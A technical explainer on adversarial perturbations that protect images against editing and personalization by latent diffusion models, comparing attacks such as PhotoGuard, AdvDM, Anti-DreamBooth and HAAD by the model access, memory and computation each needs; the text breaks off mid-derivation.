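# Grey-box adversarial attacks on diffusion models

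## Latent diffusion models, adversarial perturbations and levels of access

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. An adversarial attack on such a model is a slight change to an input, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model fail. Most research on these attacks aims to protect images. A photographer or artist perturbs a picture before posting it, so that anyone who later feeds it to a diffusion model gets a spoiled edit or a poor imitation of the style.

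The attacks differ in how much of the model the person computing the perturbation needs access to. White-box attacks use the whole model, including the large denoising network. Black-box attacks use only the images the model returns, or don't use the model at all. Grey-box attacks use part of the model, which in work on image protection is most often the image encoder, a small network that processes the input image first. Whether one part is enough depends on what it does when someone edits an image.

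### How a latent diffusion model edits a picture

Most of these attacks target latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computing power, because training the strongest pixel-based models of the time often took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. The openly available Stable Diffusion models use this design.

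Suppose that someone has a photograph of a white cow on a beach and asks for a black cow instead. The example comes from Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, the paper behind the protection tool PhotoGuard. The photograph first enters the VAE encoder, where VAE stands for variational autoencoder. For every number in the latent code, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance. Its output for an image $x$ is therefore a Gaussian distribution, and the model draws the latent code $z_0$ from it:

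$$q(z|x) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)), \qquad z_0 = \mu + \sigma \cdot \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

This distribution is the encoder's posterior, from which the Posterior Collapse Attack takes its name. In the text-to-image model of Rombach and colleagues, the encoder compresses a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, into an array of 32 by 32 by 4, or 4,096 numbers. The training loss includes a term that pulls the posterior toward a standard normal distribution, but its weight is only about one millionth because the designers wanted the decoder to recover the image faithfully.

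The model then adds noise to the code. A single noising step shrinks the code slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, $z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, with $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. Sums of independent Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so any number of such steps collapses into one formula, which Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, derive for the pixel version:

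$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_t$$

At a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noised code is 0.8 times the original code plus 0.6 times the noise. If a protective perturbation has changed one number in the original code by 1, the corresponding noised number changes by 0.8, while the random noise added to it has a standard deviation of 0.6. Less of the perturbation reaches the denoiser when the edit uses more noise.

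The amount of noise added is adjustable. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) showed in *SDEdit* that a user can edit a picture without retraining the model by adding noise up to an intermediate time and denoising from there. The noise removes fine detail but leaves the coarse layout. More noise makes the result more realistic but less like the source. They found that starting between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way to pure noise worked well for reasonable inputs such as stroke paintings. They applied this process to pixels, while a latent diffusion model applies it to the image's latent code.

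The denoiser now takes over. In older models it is a UNet, a convolutional network that shrinks and re-expands its input; many newer models use a diffusion transformer. It receives the noised code, the step number $t$ and the prompt, which a separate text encoder $\tau$ has turned into a list of vectors. Cross-attention layers inside the UNet connect the two: the image code supplies the queries and the text vectors supply the keys and values, so each region of the picture can draw on the words that concern it. During training the denoiser learned to predict the noise in the code. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, prompts $c$, noise samples and steps:

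$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(c))\|^2 \,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights. To edit the cow, the model subtracts a scaled part of the predicted noise, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats with the cleaner code:

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \left( z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\, \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(c)) \right) + \sigma_t\, \varepsilon$$

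The $\sigma_t$ in this step sets the amount of fresh noise and is unrelated to the encoder's $\sigma$. The denoiser usually makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours* (2025), a paper on protecting faces, gives their combination as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one. A larger $w$ pushes the picture harder toward the prompt. After the last step, the VAE decoder turns the clean code into pixels in a single pass.

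In inpainting, the user supplies a mask to change only part of a picture, and the model holds the rest fixed while it denoises. Editing models that follow written instructions can also condition every denoising step on the source image. *SPIN* (2026), a paper on image protection, formally describes its target this way. In all these cases, the source picture reaches the denoiser through an encoder.

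### Editing and personalization

Personalization, unlike editing, changes the model's weights. Someone fine-tunes the model on a few pictures of a person or in an artist's style, and it then produces new pictures of that person or in that style. *DIA* (2025), a paper on attacking one editing technique, describes editing and personalization as the two major uses of real images with diffusion models. Researchers have built protections against both.

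The difference matters to a protector because a perturbation that works in one setting may well fail in the other. In an edit, the protected picture passes through a fixed model once, and the perturbation has to disrupt that pass. In personalization, the picture is training data. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights many times to minimize the noise-prediction loss on the picture, which is no longer used once training ends. A survey of the field, *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), accordingly treats protection against editing as a separate line of work, though it lists one method, Anti-Diffusion, that targets both. Editing is also easier for the misuser. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) concedes that customized models imitate better, but notes that direct editing with a ready-made Stable Diffusion model takes minimal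 coding knowledge and little computing power.

### Perturbations, budgets and one step of PGD

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is an array of small changes, one for each colour value in the image. No value may change by more than the perturbation budget $\eta$, for example 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta$. It is a rough substitute for what people can see, but a computer can enforce it exactly.

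Within the budget, protectors pursue different goals. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, describe two. Some methods push the edited output toward the source image with a watermark-like pattern over it. Others, including their own, push the edit of the protected image as far as possible from the edit of the clean one:

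$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

where $f$ is the editing model and $D$ a perceptual distance between two images. The protector cannot know which prompt the editor will type or which random noise the model will draw. The formulation in *SPIN* takes this into account by fixing the perturbation first and then testing it on instructions and random draws that played no part in computing it.

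The usual way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied on image classifiers. Each step computes the gradient of some loss $L$ with respect to the image, moves every value by a fixed amount $s$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the budget:

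$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left( x^k + s \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L) \right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the clipping. For example, if the red value of one pixel is originally 120 and the budget is 16, the value must stay between 104 and 136. Earlier steps might have brought it to 135, where the gradient is 0.0004. The gradient is positive, so a higher red value means a higher loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a step size of 2 raises the value to 137, and clipping returns it to 136. Had the gradient been −0.0004, the value would have dropped to 133. A protector who wants to lower a loss, such as the distance to a chosen target image, subtracts the step instead of adding it.

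A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for all of them, so each step changes them all at once. Eight steps of this size from the unperturbed image can use up the perturbation budget.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from small classifiers of digits and thumbnail photographs. It is harder to apply to diffusion models because their noise-prediction loss depends on a random timestep and a random noise sample, so each PGD step uses a somewhat different loss.

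### Why the protector counts as the attacker

In machine learning, an attacker is anyone who builds an input to make a model fail. A protector is therefore an attacker, and uses the same mathematics that would make a classifier misclassify a road sign. The editor counts as an ordinary user, even if they are putting someone's face into a scene that never took place.

Authors deal with this awkwardness differently. Salman and colleagues speak of "immunizing" an image by adversarially attacking the diffusion model. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call the editor the adversary and the protector the image owner. "Defence" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean the perturbation that shields a photograph or the cleaning step that restores the model's ability to edit it. The terms "protector" and "editor" avoid this ambiguity.

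Other papers with confusingly similar titles use diffusion models to fool other systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, sort the roles of diffusion models in adversarial pipelines into six classes. In five of them, the diffusion model helps to produce the attack, for instance as a generator trained for the purpose or as a frozen model whose latent code the attacker perturbs. In the sixth, the diffusion model is the target. *ScoreAdv* (2025) belongs to one of the first five, since it uses a diffusion model to generate natural-looking images that a classifier gets wrong. A protective perturbation has to disrupt the diffusion model itself, and does not need one to generate the attack in the way *ScoreAdv* does.

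### What access consists of

"Access to the model" covers several things that a protector can hold separately.

- The weights of a component. Whoever has the VAE encoder's weights can run the encoder at home and compute gradients through it. The weights of the denoiser, text encoder and decoder are separate items, and the denoiser's are by far the largest download.
- The layer structure. Some attacks act on particular attention matrices or internal features, so their authors must know where in the denoiser to find them. An attack that uses only a component's final output can treat the component as a sealed function.
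- Gradients. PGD needs the gradient of its loss with respect to the image, and for that it needs every component that lies between the image and the point where the protector measures the loss.
- Intermediate outputs, such as the noise that the denoiser predicts at each step. A person can record and compare these numbers without holding any weights.
- Final outputs, the finished pictures that a commercial service returns.
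- Settings: the prompt, the sampler and its number of steps, the amount of added noise, the random seed. The editor picks these, and the protector usually has to guess.

Grey-box and white-box attacks on editing differ mostly in which parts of the model the gradient must pass through. If the protector measures the loss on the latent code, the gradient passes only through the encoder. If the loss is the error in the predicted noise, the gradient also passes through the denoiser. If the loss is measured on the finished picture, the gradient passes through the encoder, every denoising step and the decoder, and the protector must also guess the prompt.

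Final outputs alone are a poor substitute for gradients. An attacker can estimate a gradient by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the results, but Nasery and colleagues estimate that a full attack takes thousands of queries and costs over 50 dollars per image. Commercial editing services take 15 to 30 seconds per call, so even a thousand queries would take about four to eight hours. Someone protecting an image against closed services also does not know which one the editor will choose.

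### Competing meanings of "grey-box"

Writers agree fairly well on what white-box and black-box mean but disagree about the levels of access between them, and some use no middle level. For example, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey mostly about malicious prompts, sorts attacks only into white-box and black-box.

*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of the risks of diffusion models, defines a grey-box attacker as someone who can extract the UNet's intermediate output at every timestep but has no access to its parameters. The definition suits membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given picture was in the training data, and the survey labels many such attacks grey-box. One family of these attacks needs only the intermediate outputs, because it compares the model's predictions along the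 denoising path with those expected for a training image.

Guo and colleagues use "grey-box" differently, to describe an attacker who has the weights of the VAE encoder but nothing from the denoiser. They put the encoder at 3.39% of the model's parameters.

Neither kind of access includes the other. The attacker defined by Wei and colleagues sees what the denoiser computes but can't run PGD on the encoder, because that requires weights to differentiate through. Guo and colleagues define a protector who can run PGD on the encoder but doesn't see the denoiser's noise predictions. Results under one definition therefore don't show what is possible under the other.

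The survey does not strictly follow its own definition, either. In its table of robustness risks, Wei and colleagues label as grey-box an attack on prompts that needs access to the CLIP text encoder, the component of Stable Diffusion that turns words into vectors. Having access to one component is much closer to what Guo's group means by grey-box than to seeing intermediate UNet outputs.

Outside diffusion models, "grey-box" has other meanings. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, applies it to partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters, or having similar training data but not the weights. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) equates grey-box attacks with transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and hopes it also fools another. Under that definition, a grey-box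 attacker may not have any part of the target model. The label for Glaze, a tool that artists use against style imitation, depends on the definition. According to *DIA*, Glaze computes its perturbation on an off-the-shelf feature extractor that stands in for the target's encoder. This would be grey-box under the 2023 survey's definition, but *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* calls Glaze a black-box tool.

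The Posterior Collapse Attack is grey-box according to its paper's title, but Nasery and colleagues list collapsing the encoder's posterior among the methods that require complete white-box access to the target. Both descriptions are defensible, since the protector has full access to the encoder and none to the rest of the model. Nasery and colleagues also say that existing protections require the prompt, which is wrong for encoder-only attacks because the image encoder receives no text. These labels are a weak guide to what a method needs, so it is safer to check which weights the protector must download and where in the model the loss is computed.

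### Measuring the damage

Researchers typically judge a protective perturbation by editing the clean image and the protected image with the same prompt and comparing the two results. Four measures are common.

| Measure | What it compares | Value for identical images | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Mean squared pixel difference, on a logarithmic scale in decibels | Infinite | Lower |
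| SSIM (structural similarity) | Local brightness, contrast and structure | 1 | Lower |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Features that a pretrained network extracts from each image | 0 | Higher |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Mean and covariance of network features across two sets of images | 0 | Higher |

When researchers compare the protected photograph with the original, the protector instead wants a high PSNR and a low LPIPS, because these scores now measure how visible the perturbation is. A perturbation that moves every pixel value by the full 16 out of 255 has a PSNR of about 24 decibels.

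Raw values should be compared with a baseline. Salman and colleagues added random noise, as strong as their perturbations, to a set of images and judged the resulting edits almost identical to edits of the clean images. These edits still had an SSIM of 0.75, a PSNR of 19.2 and an FID of 82.6, compared with 0.58, 14.9 and 130.6 for their encoder attack. Most of the drop in SSIM from a perfect 1 to 0.58 therefore also occurs with random noise, and only the remainder is due to the attack.

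FID needs particular care because it estimates statistics of whole sets of images, and small sets inflate it. Rombach and colleagues computed it from 50,000 generated samples for their main results, whereas Salman and colleagues had 60 edits. FID values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the attacks are similar. All four measures also register differences regardless of their cause, so a convincing black cow in a different pose scores as damage. For this reason, Salman and colleagues also used the image-text model CLIP to check how well each edited image still matched its prompt.

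## What white-box attacks need to know about the denoiser

AdvDM, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth make the denoiser's noise predictions worse. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack pushes the finished edit toward a chosen picture, and HAAD targets layers deep inside the UNet. All five of these white-box attacks need the denoiser's weights, but only HAAD also requires the protector to know how the network is built.

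### Making the noise harder to predict

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, developed AdvDM to stop people from imitating painters with diffusion models. They wanted a protected image $x+\delta$ to be improbable under the model, so they looked for the $\delta$ that makes $p_\theta(x+\delta)$ as small as possible. Nobody can compute that probability in practice for a diffusion model, but the training loss is an upper bound on its negative logarithm. AdvDM raises the training loss instead:

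$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\, \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\|^2 \,\right], \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the VAE encoder. Raising an upper bound on a quantity does not guarantee that the quantity rises, so this step is a heuristic, and the evidence for AdvDM comes from its experiments.

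Each PGD step draws a random timestep and a random noise sample, adds the noise to the latent code, runs the denoiser once and compares its prediction with the noise drawn. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = 2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top} J_{\theta}^{\top} \left( \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \varepsilon \right)$$

where $J_\theta$ holds the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the noised code, and $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ those of the latent code with respect to the pixels. The denoiser's weights enter through $J_\theta$.

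Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM mainly against textual inversion, a personalization technique that leaves the model unchanged and learns a vector for one new word from a few pictures. On photographs of airplanes, with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps, AdvDM raised the FID of the generated pictures from 55.2 to 186.1. The FID was 122.9 with 10 steps and 211.9 with 1,000, so averaging over more random draws strengthened the attack, but with diminishing returns.

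An attack on the encoder alone reached an FID of 175.3 and did slightly better than AdvDM on precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones. The encoder attack mostly put noise in the background, while AdvDM distorted the shape and colour of the airplanes. A perturbation computed on an ordinary image classifier had almost no effect on FID (56.9).

In *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023), two of the AdvDM researchers combined both losses. Mist raises the noise-prediction loss and at the same time pulls the latent code toward that of a chosen target image $y$:

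$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\, w\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2 - \|\mathcal{E}(y) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\|_2 \,\right]$$

The weight $w$ is 10,000 by default. Liang and Wu compared the terms on paintings by Van Gogh, with a budget of 17/255. Under textual inversion, the denoiser term alone gave an FID of 465.8 and the encoder term alone 419.4, compared with 237.6 for clean paintings. Under DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model's own weights, the encoder term gave the higher FID, at 392.9, compared with 376.2 for the denoiser term and 274.4 for clean paintings. Cropping and resizing the paintings before DreamBooth training removed the denoiser term's effect (267.3, against 279.5 for clean paintings treated the same way), but the encoder term still gave 353.9.

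Liang and Wu attribute the reversal to DreamBooth changing the denoiser but usually not the image encoder, so a perturbation computed on the original denoiser has to work against a different one. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Mist* is an unfinished preprint, each FID comes from about 50 generated pictures, and the combined loss gave erratic results. It did better than both of its parts under DreamBooth at the default weight (444.9) but worse than both under textual inversion (371.1).

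### Attacking a model that is still learning

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, took on the changing denoiser directly. DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a few photographs with a prompt such as "a photo of sks person", so that the rare string "sks" comes to stand for that person. The imitator trains on the perturbed photographs, and the protector wants the resulting model to be bad at the clean ones:

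$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; L(\theta^*, x) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\mathrm{DB}}(\theta, x+\delta)$$

$L$ is the noise-prediction loss with a prompt. $L_{\mathrm{DB}}$ is DreamBooth's own loss, which adds a term to keep the model able to generate other people. The difficulty is that $\theta^*$ depends on $\delta$: an exact solution would require a full fine-tuning run for every candidate perturbation. The main method of Le and colleagues approximates it with a surrogate model, in repeated rounds:

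1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy on a few clean photographs of the person.
2. Run PGD on the photographs that need protection, raising the copy's noise-prediction loss.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photographs, and start the next round from there.

The last step keeps the surrogate close to the model an imitator would end up with, since the imitator only has perturbed photographs.

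On VGGFace2, a set of face photographs, the share of generated pictures without a detectable face rose from 7% to 63%. The identity score, which measures how closely the generated faces match the person's real photographs, fell from 0.63 to 0.33. A simpler variant, which fine-tunes the surrogate once on clean photographs and then leaves it fixed, reached 56% with the same identity score. On CelebA-HQ, another set of face photographs, the simpler variant did slightly better, with 34% against 31%. Alternating between updating the images and updating the surrogate therefore seems to have helped less than one would expect.

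Le and colleagues also tried steering the model toward a fixed target image instead of just raising the loss. With this method, 7% of faces on VGGFace2 were undetectable, the same as with no protection.

### Steering the finished edit

Salman and colleagues measured the loss at the other end of the model. Their diffusion attack runs the whole edit and compares the resulting picture with a target such as a plain grey image:

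$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \| f(x+\delta) - x_{\mathrm{targ}} \|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the whole edit, from encoding to decoding. Computing the gradient through all of it exhausted the memory on a 40 GB GPU, so the attack backpropagates through only a few denoising steps.

The diffusion attack was designed because edits still followed the prompt after the simpler encoder attack. When a photograph of two men at a tennis match was protected with the encoder attack and then edited with a prompt asking for a wedding, the result had visible flaws but still showed the men in wedding suits. With the diffusion attack, the suits disappeared. The diffusion attack was also stronger on average over 60 edits, with an SSIM of 0.50 and an FID of 167.6, compared with 0.58 and 130.6 for the encoder attack. The SSIM values varied by about 0.1 from image to image, so the diffusion attack was probably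 not stronger for every photograph.

### Choosing layers inside the UNet

Later attacks use knowledge of what particular layers do. Researchers call the features in the UNet's middle block, where the array is smallest, "h-space". Earlier work had found that shifting these features changes meaningful properties of the picture, such as a person's facial appearance. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, built HAAD around this block. Like Anti-DreamBooth, it trains a surrogate while perturbing the image, but it freezes all the weights except those of the middle block, $W_h$. Each iteration computes two gradients of the same noise-prediction loss and moves in opposite directions:

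$$W_h \leftarrow W_h - l\,\nabla_{W_h} L(W_h, x+\delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta + s \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(W_h, x+\delta)),\, -\eta,\, \eta\right)$$

The attack updates the weights to lower the loss, with learning rate $l$, and updates the perturbation to raise it. The pixel gradient is the ordinary one and passes through the whole denoiser. The choice of layer only determines which weights are updated.

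HAAD-KV narrows this further, to the key and value matrices in the middle block's cross-attention. Xu and colleagues chose them because personalization changes them substantially. These matrices have 5.24 million parameters, about 5% of the 97.03 million that HAAD updates. The supporting theory assumes that anyone who later fine-tunes on the protected image will end up with weights similar to the surrogate's. Xu and colleagues expect this but do not prove it.

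They computed the perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 4/255, half of AdvDM's original budget. The table shows their results for 10 people from CelebA-HQ. The imitator uses DreamBooth with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small additions to the weights. CAAT is an earlier attack that updates the cross-attention layers throughout the model.

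| Protection | Pictures without a detectable face | Identity score (lower is better protection) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.690 |
| AdvDM | 0.5% | 0.763 |
| CAAT | 8.0% | 0.555 |
| HAAD | 8.5% | 0.518 |
| HAAD-KV | 10.0% | 0.508 |

HAAD-KV came first in 10 of the 12 comparisons that Xu and colleagues made across datasets and personalization methods, though its lead over CAAT was often small. Nine out of ten generated pictures still contained a detectable face. A perturbation of 16/255 made the generated pictures almost unrecognizable, but above 8/255 the perturbation starts to show when someone zooms in.

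In the same test, AdvDM raised the identity score, so the generated faces resembled the person more than they did without protection. With Custom Diffusion, a technique that fine-tunes attention layers, AdvDM lowered the score only from 0.691 to 0.672. The people who ran this test were promoting a rival method and used a smaller budget than AdvDM's own. But the result agrees with Liang and Wu's finding that AdvDM's loss weakens once fine-tuning changes the denoiser.

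At this budget, perturbations that interfere with fine-tuning barely disturb editing. Xu and colleagues tested them on SDEdit in what they call a preliminary study. On faces, HAAD-KV lowered a multi-scale version of SSIM from 0.364 to 0.335, and AdvDM lowered it to 0.356.

An attack can also put the layers into the loss itself. *Privacy Protection in Personalized Diffusion Models via Targeted Cross-Attention Adversarial Attack* describes one called CoPSAM, which makes the cross-attention of the perturbed image differ as much as possible from that of the clean one. With $A_\theta$ for what the cross-attention layers compute and $D$ for a measure of difference, its objective has the form

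$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; D\left(A_\theta(x+\delta),\, A_\theta(x)\right)$$

### Needing gradients and needing the layer structure

All these attacks compute gradients by automatic differentiation. The software records each operation and its inputs while the model runs, then works backward through the record, multiplying by each operation's derivative, until it reaches the pixels. The protector only has to write down the loss. For AdvDM, this takes a few lines of code that call the denoiser as a function, and the protector doesn't need to know whether the denoiser is a UNet or a diffusion transformer.

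However, the attacker does need the weights. Suppose one operation in the network multiplies its input by a weight of 3. During backpropagation, the software multiplies the gradient by 3 as well. If the weight were −3, the gradient would change sign and PGD would move the pixel the other way. Someone who knows about the multiplication from a published description, but doesn't know the weight, can't tell whether to make the pixel lighter or darker.

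The attacks therefore have different requirements:

| Attack | Components the gradient passes through | Layers the protector must locate | Other inputs to the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | Encoder, denoiser | None | None |
| Mist | Encoder, denoiser | None | A target image |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Encoder, denoiser | None | The training prompt; extra clean photographs of the person |
| PhotoGuard's diffusion attack | Encoder, denoiser, decoder | None | A target image; the editing prompt and sampler settings |
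| HAAD | Encoder, denoiser | The UNet's middle block | The training prompt |
| HAAD-KV | Encoder, denoiser | Key and value matrices in the middle block's cross-attention | The training prompt |

Anyone who downloads an open model gets the code that defines its layers along with the weights, so the layer structure is rarely secret. But an attack that depends on this structure is harder to reuse on a different model. A protector can rerun AdvDM on a diffusion transformer after adjusting the loss to whatever quantity that model predicts. HAAD uses the UNet's middle block, which a diffusion transformer doesn't have. The protector would have to pick other layers, and the evidence about h-space doesn't show which ones would serve the same purpose. CoPSAM depends on the architecture even more, because its loss can't be computed on a model without cross-attention layers.

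### Prompts, timesteps and samplers

An attacker with full access to the model still does not know what choices the editor or imitator will make later. AdvDM does not depend on most of these choices, because its loss uses no prompt or sampler and its random timesteps cover every noise level that an edit might use.

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth both draw timesteps at random, so some of their optimization steps use large timesteps. According to *SimAC* (2024), a later paper on protecting faces, the gradients there are nearly zero, which makes the optimization ineffective. The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ in the gradient formula is one reason to expect such small gradients, since it shrinks the gradient tenfold when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01. Because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, a nearly worthless gradient still moves each pixel as far as a useful one, and can undo earlier progress.

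Anti-DreamBooth depends on the prompt because its surrogate is trained with one. Le and colleagues call the setting "white-box" when the protector knows the imitator's base model, training prompt and identifying string, and "gray-box" when any of these is unknown. Even in their grey-box setting, the protector computes gradients through a complete denoiser, so the term does not mean encoder-only access.

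When the imitator replaced "sks" with "t@t", the share of pictures without a detectable face on VGGFace2 dropped from 63% to 34%, though the identity score stayed low at 0.30. When the imitator instead trained with "a dslr portrait of sks person" and generated with "a photo of sks person", the model produced detectable faces as often as an unprotected one. The faces looked normal but mostly did not match the person, with an identity score of only 0.15. Le and colleagues report no unprotected model trained with the "dslr portrait" prompt, so the change of wording between training and generation may account for part of the mismatch.

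These attacks also assume that the imitator has no clean photographs. With two clean and two perturbed photographs, 29% of the generated images had no detectable face. With three clean ones, the share fell to 8%, about the same as with no protection.

PhotoGuard's diffusion attack requires the most guesses, because $f$ includes the prompt, the guidance strength and the number of denoising steps. Salman and colleagues tested it under favourable conditions. They searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the clean photograph, then used the same seed to edit the protected one. This ensures that the perturbation, rather than an unlucky seed, causes the damage. But an editor who gets a spoiled picture can try another seed, and the experiment does not measure how often that would succeed.

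## The computing cost of gradients through the denoiser

PhotoGuard's diffusion attack also takes the most computing power, because every PGD step involves a whole edit. Salman and colleagues used 200 PGD steps to protect an image and 100 denoising steps to edit it. Computing gradients through the whole edit would take 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes through the denoiser for each photograph, and guidance would double both numbers. Someone with enough time could run them all, but backpropagation makes memory a harder limit.

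### Why memory grows with every denoising step

Backpropagation multiplies derivatives, and many of them depend on values computed in the forward pass. If an operation turns $a$ into $a^2$, for example, its derivative is $2a$, so computing it requires the value of $a$. Denoisers contain many operations like this. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and the derivative of that product with respect to a query is the key. The software therefore keeps these intermediate values, known as activations, until the backward pass has used them. When it only has to generate an image, it can discard most of them almost immediately.

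An edit uses the same denoiser at every step, so its weights take up memory only once. The activations are different each time because the latent code has changed. For an edit with $K$ steps, the memory needed is roughly

$$M \approx M_{\mathrm{fixed}} + K \cdot M_{\mathrm{step}}$$

where $M_{\mathrm{fixed}}$ covers the weights and the activations of the encoder and decoder, and $M_{\mathrm{step}}$ covers the denoiser's activations in one step.

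Suppose a protector runs 40 PGD iterations through an edit with 4 denoising steps. Each iteration runs the encoder, the four denoising steps and the decoder, then backpropagates through all of them. This adds up to 160 forward and 160 backward passes through the denoiser. An encoder-only attack with 40 iterations needs 40 forward and 40 backward passes through the encoder, and never runs the denoiser.

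The encoder is a small part of the model, but attacking it alone does not reduce memory use in proportion, because it processes the image at full resolution and its activations are large too. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured about 8 GB for an encoder attack on images of 512 by 512 pixels. AdvDM, whose gradient passes through the denoiser once per iteration, took about 16 GB. If each further denoising step added another 8 GB, a 40 GB graphics processor would be full after about four steps.

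### Differentiating fewer steps

The simplest way to save memory is to differentiate fewer steps, as Salman and colleagues did, which means the protector optimizes against a shortened or partial version of the edit. *Immune2V* (2026), a paper on protecting images against models that turn them into videos, used an extremely shortened version of PhotoGuard's diffusion attack as a comparison for its own method. Backpropagating through the generation of 17 frames took too much memory, so the attack was reduced to one frame and 10 denoising steps. The comparison therefore does not show how well the attack would work with its full gradient.

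The diffusion attack can still take a lot of time and memory on a single image. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports both for two attacks, EA and DA, which appear to be PhotoGuard's encoder and diffusion attacks. On a GPU, EA took 8 seconds and 6.5 GB of memory per image, while DA took 212 seconds and 30.8 GB. On a CPU, EA took about 5 minutes and DA about 45.

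The diffusion attack's extra computation achieved little in that paper's black-box test. Edits had an SSIM of 0.451 with the encoder attack and 0.441 with the diffusion attack, and the encoder attack did more damage by LPIPS (0.605 against 0.544). The diffusion attack had been clearly stronger in Salman and colleagues' own test, which used full access to the model. The 2026 paper's own method uses one perturbation for all images, so protecting each new image takes almost no computation.

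AdvDM reduces computation by running the denoiser at only one random timestep per iteration. Forty iterations then take 40 forward and 40 backward passes through the denoiser, and the memory needed does not depend on how many steps the editor will use. However, each gradient reflects only one noise level and one noise sample, and the loss does not measure the finished picture.

*SPIN* estimates the result of the edit without running all of it. The method takes an intermediate state of the denoising process and estimates the clean latent code from it in a single step. For a denoiser that predicts noise, rearranging the noising formula gives such an estimate:

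$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(c))}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The protector can then compare the predicted edits of the clean and protected images without differentiating through the remaining steps. A one-step estimate depends on the state it starts from, so *SPIN* optimizes the perturbation over randomly varied nearby states.

### Recomputing activations instead of storing them

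Activation checkpointing keeps the full gradient but uses less memory. During the forward pass, the software saves only the latent code that enters each denoising step and discards the activations inside the denoiser. For the backward pass, it takes the code that entered the last step, runs that step again with its activations recorded, and computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \left(\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t-1}}$$

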